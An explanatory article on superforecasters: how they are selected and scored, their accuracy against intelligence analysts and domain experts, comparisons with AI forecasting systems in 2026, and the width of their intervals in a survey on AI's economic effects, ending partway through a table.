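# Superforecasters on AI: track record, width of their intervals, and weight on timelines

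## Who are superforecasters, and how is a forecast scored?

A superforecaster is a person whose probability forecasts have proved unusually accurate in a forecasting tournament. The word dates from a geopolitical competition that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. People earn the title through their track record rather than their knowledge of a subject. More recently, researchers have also asked superforecasters how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be by a given date and how they will affect the economy. They have compared the answers with those of domain experts, such as economists and AI researchers, chosen for their knowledge of the field. How much weight the superforecasters' answers deserve depends on what skill they have demonstrated, which in turn depends on how the organisers picked them and what the scores measured.

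### Selection

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. Five university-based teams competed to put the most accurate probabilities on world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, run by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project chose the first superforecasters. In the first year, 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, began forecasting questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italian prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their answers as often as they liked. The researchers divided the volunteers among twelve experimental conditions,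 which differed in training and in how far people worked together. At the end of the year, they took the five best performers from each condition and grouped these sixty people into five elite teams.

The paper calls the sixty the top 2%, though sixty out of 2,246 is nearer 3%. Because five were chosen from each condition, someone who came sixth in a strong condition could lose a place to a less accurate forecaster from a weak one. Both problems are minor. The project repeated the exercise, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines superforecasters as the top 2% at the end of each year, out of thousands of volunteers who together forecast more than 500 events.

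Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) summarise the method as starting with thousands of forecasters, asking them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. The short horizon makes this practical, because the organisers need the answers before they can rank anyone. It also means the method selects for skill at forecasting over that horizon.

After the tournament, the project became a company, Good Judgment Inc., which runs a public site called Good Judgment Open and promotes some of its best users to superforecaster. Warren Hatch, the company's chief executive, says it considers only people who have forecast on at least 100 questions (Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*). Besides accuracy, Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* mentions collegiality and the quality of a person's comments. The company now has nearly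 200 professionals in its network, according to its page *Who are the Superforecasters?*

Surveys tend to accept both routes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public, accepted both and reports that most superforecasters qualified through the original tournament. The survey opened in October 2025, so the results that earned most of them the title were at least ten years old by then.

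People often confuse other groups of skilled forecasters with superforecasters. The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Pro Forecasters of Metaculus, a rival forecasting site, as "top professional superforecasters". Hatch objects that they are not superforecasters. Good Judgment owns "Superforecaster" as a trademark, so it has a commercial as well as a scientific reason to control how the word is used. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, Pros need at least 75 resolved questions, a year's experience, high places on the site's leaderboards and a history of clear comments. In a reply to Hatch in July 2026, Metaculus added that every current Pro has at least 176 resolved questions and that the median Pro has over 900. Comparing the Pros' actual records with Good Judgment's minimum is not quite fair, but the records do show that the Pros are not novices who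 got lucky.

According to its *Team achievements* page, the small forecasting team Samotsvety won the 2021 season of the forecasting competition CSET-Foretell (later INFER) with a relative score of −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up (lower is better). Eight of the sixteen members listed on the page have Good Judgment's superforecaster title, but the three people who made up the winning team do not. The title therefore misses some very good forecasters, as one would expect when getting it requires entering a particular competition. Findings about superforecasters describe one selected population, and evidence about Metaculus Pros or Samotsvety has to be assessed separately.

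### Scoring a probability

On most tournament questions, a forecaster gives the probability that an event will happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

In a worked example from Mellers and colleagues' 2014 paper, a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening, and so a 10% chance of not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Because the rule squares errors, it penalizes confident misses heavily, and one such miss adds as much to a forecaster's total as 81 confident hits. Statisticians also call the rule "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

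This version of the score adds up the error on both "yes" and "no", and it runs from 0 to 2. A second version counts only the error on "yes" and runs from 0 to 1. On that version, the same 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. For yes/no questions, the first version is always exactly double the second, so a published score is ambiguous unless it is labeled. A score of 0.25 is what a person gets on the 0–1 scale by answering 50% to everything, but it is a respectable result on the 0–2 scale. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write out both terms of the sum for a 60% forecast that came true, but they give the answer as 0.16, which is the one-sided score, instead of 0.32.

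Scores are also hard to compare because questions differ in difficulty. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates reference points on the tournament's 0–2 scale. Someone who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, scores 0.32. Spreading the odds evenly over all the options would have scored 0.53 on one year's questions (slightly worse than 0.50, because some questions had more than two options). The same person would score better on easier questions without being more skilled, so two forecasters can be compared safely only when both have answered the same questions at about the same time. Timing matters because both the tournament and Good Judgment Open average a person's score over the days a forecast stood, and most questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

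A Brier score reflects two separate abilities. One is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The tournament's forecasters, for example, were poorly calibrated when they said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, because they were right only about 70% of the time.

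The second ability is telling likely events from unlikely ones, which the literature calls resolution. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and she scores 0.50 on the 0–2 scale. Another forecaster says 90% on fifty of the questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 do. He is also perfectly calibrated but scores a better 0.18, and the whole difference comes from resolution. In a 2014 analysis, Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the superforecasters' lead over other participants to resolution, although the superforecasters were also better calibrated.

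### Scoring a range

Many important questions about AI have a number or a date as the answer, such as the rate of economic growth in 2030. For these questions, researchers ask forecasters for percentiles. Karger and colleagues, for example, asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles on selected questions. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th. The range between these two values is an 80% interval, and over many questions such intervals should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

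The share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals is called coverage, which is calibration for intervals. Coverage alone is a poor target, because a forecaster could get exactly 80% on ten questions by giving absurdly wide ranges on eight and absurdly narrow ones on two. Width matters too, and statisticians call a narrow interval sharp. Sharpness alone is also a poor target, since anyone can give recklessly narrow intervals. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) says intervals should be as narrow as possible while still covering about the stated share of outcomes.

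The interval score combines the two. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) credits it to a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), the score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance by which the interval misses the outcome, where α is the share of outcomes that the interval should leave out. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the distance is multiplied by ten. Lower scores are again better.

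Take two forecasters who give ranges for the same quantity:

| 80% interval | Score if the outcome is 3 | Score if the outcome is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 3 + (10 × 3) = 33 |
| 0 to 6 | 6 | 6 + (10 × 1) = 16 |

The narrow range scores better when both contain the outcome and much worse when both miss. Which is the better forecast depends on how often outcomes like 7 occur. If 3 and 7 were the only possibilities, the narrow range would have the better average score as long as 7 occurred less than 15% of the time. A narrow interval is therefore not evidence of overconfidence until the outcomes are known.

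The multiplier of ten rewards forecasters for reporting their honest range. Raising the top of the range slightly adds one penalty point per unit of width for certain, and removes ten per unit if the outcome lies higher still. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of an outcome above the top is more than one in ten, so the forecaster does best by setting the top at the 90th percentile.

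The score is in the units of the question, so a simple average over a question about dollars and a question about percentages mostly reflects the dollar question. It also takes many outcomes to learn much about a forecaster's coverage. A forecaster whose 80% intervals are exactly right will still have six or fewer of ten independent outcomes fall inside them about 12% of the time. Ten questions on AI progress are hardly independent, because one surprising year can push all the outcomes in the same direction.

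### From yes/no questions to intervals

Superforecasters earned their title mainly on yes/no questions, and the calibration curves in Mellers and colleagues' 2014 paper cover only those. When a question concerned a quantity, forecasters usually chose among ranges that the question writer had set. For example, Built In's *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions* describes a question on how many people in California would have died of COVID-19 by the end of June, for which the superforecasters chose among five ranges. Good Judgment Open uses the same format, with a special scoring rule that gives credit for near misses. A forecaster who has to supply a 10th and a 90th percentile has no such ranges as a guide.

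There is also a mathematical gap, because a yes/no question about a quantity tests a forecaster's distribution at only one threshold. Suppose the right distribution for some quantity is a bell curve centred on 100, with an 80% interval from 74 to 126. A forecaster also centres on 100 but gives too narrow an interval, from 87 to 113. If the question is whether the figure will exceed 100, the forecaster's answer of 50% is exactly right. Over a thousand similar questions, the forecaster will look very well calibrated, even though the 80% intervals contain the outcome only about 48% of the time. Yes/no questions could expose the error only if they asked about thresholds well away from the middle. For example, the forecaster gives a 10% chance to anything above 113, when the real chance is 26%. According to Kokotajlo, the tournament's organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay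 between 10% and 90%. The ends of an 80% interval correspond to the limits of that range.

The skill may still transfer to intervals. A careful forecaster can build an interval from yes/no judgements by raising a threshold until the chance of exceeding it seems to be 10%. If events that the forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, the interval will have good coverage. Only scored intervals can show whether superforecasters do this, and whether they do it well on unfamiliar subjects.

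### Combining a group's intervals

A published interval usually combines many people's ranges into one. There are two common ways to do this, and the choice between them can change the interval's width enormously.

Suppose Ines expects economic growth of 2% a year, with an 80% interval of 1 to 3, and Karl expects 6%, with an interval of 5 to 7. One way to combine their forecasts is to take the median of each percentile separately. With two people the median is the midpoint, so the group's 10th percentile is 3 and its 90th is 5. That interval is two points wide, the same as each of theirs. Another way is to pool the whole distributions, giving each person half the weight. If both forecasts are bell curves, the pooled distribution has peaks around 2 and 6, and its 80% interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7. This interval is more than five points wide, and all the extra width comes from their disagreement.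 If Ines and Karl had given the same range, both methods would give that range unchanged.

The narrower result is also odd, since Ines and Karl each see only about a 10% chance of growth between 3% and 5%. Medians can also leave out a minority's view entirely. If seven forecasters out of ten agree with Ines and three with Karl, the median method gives a range of 1% to 3%, while pooling gives roughly 1.2% to 6.3%.

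However, Taylor (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, reports the argument that pooling tends to produce distributions that are too wide, and proposes a compromise between pooling and averaging percentiles. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that the pooled spread is too wide if each expert's own spread is right, but that pooling can be a useful correction if the experts are overconfident. The better method therefore depends on whether the forecasters are overconfident, which is in doubt when superforecasters make forecasts about AI.

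For their main results, Karger and colleagues use the median of each percentile, which they say averages out noise in people's answers. To show disagreement, they pool fitted distributions. The two methods give different intervals from the same economists' answers about growth up to 2030 in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks: 1.2% to 5.5% with medians and 1.2% to 6.4% with pooling.

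## How accurate have superforecasters been outside AI?

Most of the evidence comes from the tournament in which superforecasters earned their title. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 people took part across all the teams and made well over a million predictions. IARPA wrote the questions and looked for events that mattered to US policy, had unambiguous outcomes and would generally resolve within a year, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017). IARPA asked, for example, whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, and whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. In the first three years the average question stayed open for 114 days and the longest for 549, so the tournament mostly tested how well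 people could forecast events months ahead.

According to Tetlock's figures, which Kokotajlo quotes, the Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and its university rivals by 30% to 70%. These percentages, like most in this literature, are reductions in the Brier score. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. The margins are for the project's combined forecasts, so they reflect its statistical methods as well as its forecasters' skill. Its best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The last step, known as extremizing, compensates for each forecaster having only part of the available evidence.

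### Training, teams and elite groups

The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. The researchers randomly chose some volunteers to take a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. They also randomly chose some to work in online teams. The sixty superforecasters worked in their own elite teams. Mellers and colleagues report these average Brier scores for the second year, on the 0–2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

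| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%, and training and teamwork together cut it by 28%. The superforecasters' error was 32% lower than the trained teams'. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last week.

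Because forecasters were randomly assigned to training and teams, the gains from both are causal effects. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret, because the researchers selected the best forecasters and put them together, with no comparison group of equally good forecasters working alone. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions against 61. Frequent updating improves a score that averages over every day a question is open, but it can't explain much of a lead that already existed in the first week.

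A follow-up paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that the sixty, as a group, held their position at the top of the rankings two years in a row. If luck had put them there in the first year, they should have slipped back towards the average in the second. Individually, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo, who puts the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years at 0.65.

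If accuracy followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that only about a quarter of one year's top 2% made the top 2% again. Many more did, plausibly because they worked in elite teams. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect of putting the best forecasters together to a "steroid injection". Some of the superforecasters' measured accuracy may therefore come from working in these teams, and they may lose that part when they answer a survey alone.

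There is still good evidence that forecasters differ in skill. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years, and found that differences in their accuracy were surprisingly stable. The best forecasters did better on tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often.

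### Calibration, and the record since 2015

The tournament's ordinary volunteers were only slightly overconfident. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. For each forecast, they took the outcome the person thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes happened. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3%). A review of earlier studies, few of which involved forecasting, had found average overconfidence of 9 points.

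Training and teamwork both reduced overconfidence, which fell from 4.3 points among untrained individuals to 0.7 among trained teams. Forecasters did worst when they claimed to be certain. Events they gave a 100% chance happened only 84% of the time, while events they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. Calibration was good from the start and did not improve with years of practice. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question did not do noticeably better on it.

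Moore and colleagues left the superforecasters out of the data for the second and third years, so their paper is weak evidence about superforecasters. It shows that educated volunteers can be well calibrated when they get clear questions, regular scores and an incentive to be accurate. The 2014 paper does cover superforecasters, with 4,364 forecasts on yes/no questions. The superforecasters were better calibrated than the trained teams but still slightly overconfident.

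The main source for the years after the tournament is *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper from Good Judgment Inc. It covers 108 questions that the company put both to its superforecasters and to the public on Good Judgment Open over six years. The questions were about elections, economics, COVID-19 and other world events, and stayed open for 214 days on average. Karvetski compared forecasts made on the same question on the same day. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.166, 36% lower than the public's 0.259. Their probabilities differed from how often events happened by an average of 1.4 percentage points, against 6.8 points for the public. Events that members of the public rated almost impossible, at 0.4% on average, happened 6.5% of the time.

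The superforecasters' lead over the public was smaller when the company combined each group's forecasts. The combined scores were 0.146 for the superforecasters and 0.195 for the public, a difference of 25%. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual forecasts, which helped the public more because its forecasts were noisier.

Karvetski's results are evidence that the skill outlasted the tournament, but they come from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. They also compare superforecasters with casual users of a website, who are much easier to beat than people who study a subject for a living. The 219 superforecasters answered 25 questions each on average, while the 14,179 people in the comparison group answered fewer than three each.

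### Did they beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The evidence doesn't support the best-known claim about superforecasters in the form repeated in Karvetski's introduction, which is that they were over 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Leech and Yagudin traced the claim to its sources in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), and readers corrected several further details in the comments.

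The figure first appeared in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, after someone leaked results from the tournament. People usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues for it, but that paper's data run from August 2013 to May 2014, so most of the forecasts were made after the column came out.

Goldstein and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts on 139 questions. One came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which runs on a classified network and is open only to US government intelligence staff. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The other came from "All Surveys Logit", the Good Judgment Project's most accurate algorithm. It weighted people's latest forecasts by their past accuracy, expertise and results on psychological tests, then moved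 the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The algorithm scored 0.15 and the classified market 0.23, a difference of about 35%.

The algorithm behind the winning forecasts drew on thousands of regular volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. A Good Judgment Inc representative confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that the comparison had no superforecaster-only pool. Even researchers from the project got this wrong in a 2017 paper, where Mellers and colleagues describe the result as superforecasters outperforming analysts by roughly 30%. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* explains that a like-for-like test was impossible, because the project had no prediction market for superforecasters that year.

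Much of the 35% probably came from how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts. A simple average of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts did notably worse than the classified market, while a prediction market the project ran with the same kind of volunteers did about as well as the classified one. One commenter suggested other explanations, such as the volunteers' small payments or a tendency among analysts to trust secret information too much. But either of those should also have produced a gap between the two markets, and there was little or none.

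Nobody has run the algorithm on the analysts' own forecasts, so the exact share is unknown. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the best of about twenty algorithms after seeing the results, although they report that several others came within 2% of it. In the project's defence, an algorithm that gives more weight to people with good records is partly measuring forecasting skill, since it picks out good forecasters much as the superforecaster title does.

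Some indirect evidence suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' classified market. According to Tetlock, whom Kokotajlo quotes, teams of superforecasters beat the project's own prediction markets by 15% to 30%. If those markets were about as good as the classified one, superforecasters might have beaten it by a similar margin. Part of that margin would again come from using polls instead of a market, since markets with little trading tend to do worse than well-aggregated polls.

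The classified market also may not represent expert opinion. Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting in government, points out that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions ranged widely. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. Analysts could choose their questions and may have kept to what they knew, but they may instead have treated the market as a break from work. Much of the information that could settle this is classified.

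Analysts normally produce written reports, which rarely contain numerical probabilities. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the classified market. They then asked experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market to read the reports and translate the wording into probabilities. In a reply, *Too soon to tell* (2019), Mandel disputes whether such a comparison can show that the market is more accurate than the reports. As Leech and Yagudin relay the objection, the readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers who forecast better themselves also produced more accurate translations (the correlation was 0.98). The scores may therefore reflect the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy. If the market is more accurate than the reports,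 beating it is a bigger achievement than critics allow, but the market's advantage has not been established.

### Forecasters against domain experts

Leech and Yagudin also looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with domain experts. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly little evidence on how forecasters compare with experts, and much of it was poor. In some studies the experts had goals other than accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to make a good group forecast.

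The best evidence was about health. In the strongest study found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one analysis, an unpublished extension of a 2021 study of disease forecasting by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters did about 3% better, far less than the 25% by which superforecasters as a group beat the public on Good Judgment Open.

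Hatch replied in the comments that most of this research did not include superforecasters, and that combining them with experts gives the best results. Because he is right about the samples, the review shows only that there is very little direct evidence for the popular belief that superforecasters are better than experts, not that the belief is false.

People often cite Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, published as a book in 2005. Many of the experts struggled to beat chance, and simple rules that extended past trends did better than all of them. The experts also did no better than the study's "dilettantes", but Leech notes that the dilettantes were themselves experts with PhDs who were forecasting outside their own field, so this isn't clear evidence in favour of generalists. The study shows that narrow specialisation added little in politics, but it had no group of proven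 forecasters to compare with the experts.

Expertise helps forecasters more in some fields than in others, and Leech and Yagudin suspected that it might help more in machine learning than in politics. They reasoned that forecasters must understand how AI systems improve with scale to predict what those systems will do next. They had only 40% confidence in their suspicion and no data on it.

### Accuracy at longer horizons

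Superforecasters, like everyone else, are less accurate the further ahead they forecast. In the table above, their error was more than three times as high in a question's first week as in its last. But they remain more accurate than other forecasters. Tetlock reports that over the four years of the tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The gap was even larger in Karvetski's comparison, where the public's error 30 days before a question resolved was higher than the superforecasters' error at any point up to 300 days before.

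These comparisons show that superforecasters stay accurate further ahead than amateurs, but not how much more accurate they are than the base rate at 300 days. The comparisons also stop at 300 days, while many questions about AI concern 2030 or later.

Nearly all the evidence on forecasts more than about two years ahead is about experts, not superforecasters. In Tetlock's 2005 study, experts making long-range forecasts in their own fields were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for people making short-range forecasts outside their fields. Kokotajlo reports that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

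Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, tested long-range forecasts on subjects that change slowly and so should be easier to predict. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would move over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the range lengthened on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. Long-range forecasts can therefore be informative on at least some slow-moving subjects, and specialists' forecasts are sometimes more informative. However, these forecasts predate the tournament by more than a decade, so they can't show how superforecasters would have done, and AI may not be a slow-moving subject.

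### Superforecasters and AI forecasters in 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, scores both on two kinds of questions. It generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes market questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

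The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system was now also ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events.

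Good Judgment Inc objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the benchmark made their forecasts in July 2024 and that nobody had collected new ones since. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it concedes that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In the tournament's experiments, trained people in teams had 22% less error during the middle weeks of a question than trained people working alone. ForecastBench may therefore understate what a team of superforecasters can do, though it is a reasonable guide to how they perform individually in a one-off survey. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

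Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. In an earlier test by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared all 527 forecasters on the benchmark with the market prices as of 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on market questions therefore means that neither has shown it can improve on the market price available to it.

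As a counterexample, Good Judgment cites forecasts of US interest rates. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, its superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and that of an AI system the *Financial Times* had tested fell below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but on the 0–2 scale a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.013 and one of 100% would have scored 0, so a single success of this kind is very weak evidence of better forecasting.

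Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and bots forecast the same questions in each season of its FutureEval tournament. The people are ten of its Pro Forecasters, a group similar to superforecasters. Metaculus also distrusts papers that claim parity with human forecasters after testing AI systems on questions that have already resolved, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

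Good Judgment points out that the Pros had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, which was true until mid-2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the Pros' average lead over a team of the ten best bots in each season. It was 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, then 8.9, 17.7 and, in the second quarter of 2025, 20.0. In spring 2026, when 173 bots entered and Metaculus scored 297 questions, the lead was only 1.25 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so the data could not show which side was better.

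## Are their intervals on AI questions narrower than those of experts?

Superforecasters as a group give less spread-out forecasts of AI's economic effects than economists or AI experts do. The difference is large on some questions and tiny on others, and a typical superforecaster's range is often no narrower than a typical economist's. Researchers have published too little about forecasts of AI's capabilities to settle whether superforecasters' intervals are narrower than experts', but the most direct comparison suggests they are wider.

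Most of the evidence comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the 54 superforecasters invited, 38 finished the survey, compared with only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, and 26 of those experts did not meet the selection criteria. The experts are therefore much more self-selected, although the researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region to match the people invited.

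### How the survey measured spread

Participants gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for five quantities in both 2030 and 2050, for a total of ten outcomes. The quantities were US economic growth (averaged over five years), labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), the unemployment rate, median household income, and the share of wealth owned by the richest 10% of households. Participants answered each question both unconditionally, taking account of everything they believed about AI and the economy, and on the assumption of a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They also gave the probability of that scenario and of two slower ones.

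Karger and colleagues then fitted a probability distribution to each person's three percentiles. They used a bell curve for growth, a gamma distribution for income, which can't be negative, and a beta distribution for the other three quantities, which must lie between 0% and 100%. In a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so someone who gives a range of 1% to 4% for growth gets a standard deviation of about 1.17 percentage points. The researchers pooled the members' distributions to describe each group, so a group's standard deviation includes disagreement among its members.

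Some people's answers did not fit together. A person's unconditional distribution should be a mixture of what they expect if AI advances rapidly and what they expect if it doesn't, weighted by the probabilities they gave. If p is the probability of the rapid scenario, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) must satisfy this equation:

unconditional variance = p × rapid variance + (1 − p) × slower variance + p(1 − p) × (difference between the two means)²

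Participants did not give percentiles for the slower scenarios, so the researchers solved the equation for the slower variance. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and a standard deviation of 3 points for growth in that scenario. The first term is then 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. If their unconditional standard deviation is 1, the right-hand side must equal 1, so the slower variance would have to be negative, which is impossible.

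The researchers dropped such cases. According to their table, this removed an average of about 10% of superforecasters and economists, 19% of AI experts and 31% of the public across the ten outcomes. (The paper's text gives a range of 11% to 21% across outcomes for economists, but the table gives 6% to 16%.) The rule tends to remove people whose unconditional ranges are too narrow for their other answers, so it may have made the AI experts' forecasts look more spread out than they were. It should matter less when comparing superforecasters with economists, because both groups lost about the same share.

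### Pooled forecasts

These are the standard deviations of each group's pooled unconditional forecasts, in percentage points except for income:

| Outcome | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 1.68 |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.29 |
| Participation, 2030 | 3.98 | 3.95 | 3.45 | 3.08 |
| Participation, 2050 | 6.73 | 6.87 | 4.90 | 5.43 |
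| Household income, 2030 | $10,568 | $9,645 | $8,036 | $9,377 |
| Household income, 2050 | $16,327 | $18,880 | $16,027 | $17,059 |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 2.29 | 2.36 |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 3.19 | 3.62 | 2.93 | 3.08 |
| Wealth share, 2030 | 3.73 | 4.45 | 3.62 | 4.59 |
| Wealth share, 2050 | 6.42 | 6.51 | 6.34 | 5.98 |

Superforecasters had a smaller standard deviation than both economists and AI experts on all ten outcomes. It was 27% below the economists' for participation in 2050 and 24% below for income in 2030, but less than 4% below on four outcomes. The median gap was about 9% with economists and 17% with AI experts.

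The public's spread was smaller still on two outcomes, participation in 2030 and the wealth share in 2050, and it was smaller than the economists' on six. The researchers did not choose members of the public for knowledge or accuracy, so a small spread does not by itself indicate forecasting skill.

### Personal uncertainty and disagreement

A group's pooled variance is the average of its members' own variances, which measures personal uncertainty, plus the variance of their central forecasts, which measures disagreement. The table below gives both parts as standard deviations, in percentage points or thousands of dollars, calculated from the shares that Karger and colleagues publish. The squares of the two standard deviations add up to the square of the total, so the standard deviations themselves do not sum to it.

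| Outcome | Uncertainty: economists | Uncertainty: AI experts | Uncertainty: superforecasters | Disagreement: economists | Disagreement: AI experts | Disagreement: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Growth, 2050 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Participation, 2030 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 3.17 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 1.37 |
| Participation, 2050 | 5.22 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.25 | 5.42 | 2.48 |
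| Income, 2030 ($000) | 10.2 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Income, 2050 ($000) | 13.5 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2.14 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 2.76 | 3.02 | 2.76 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
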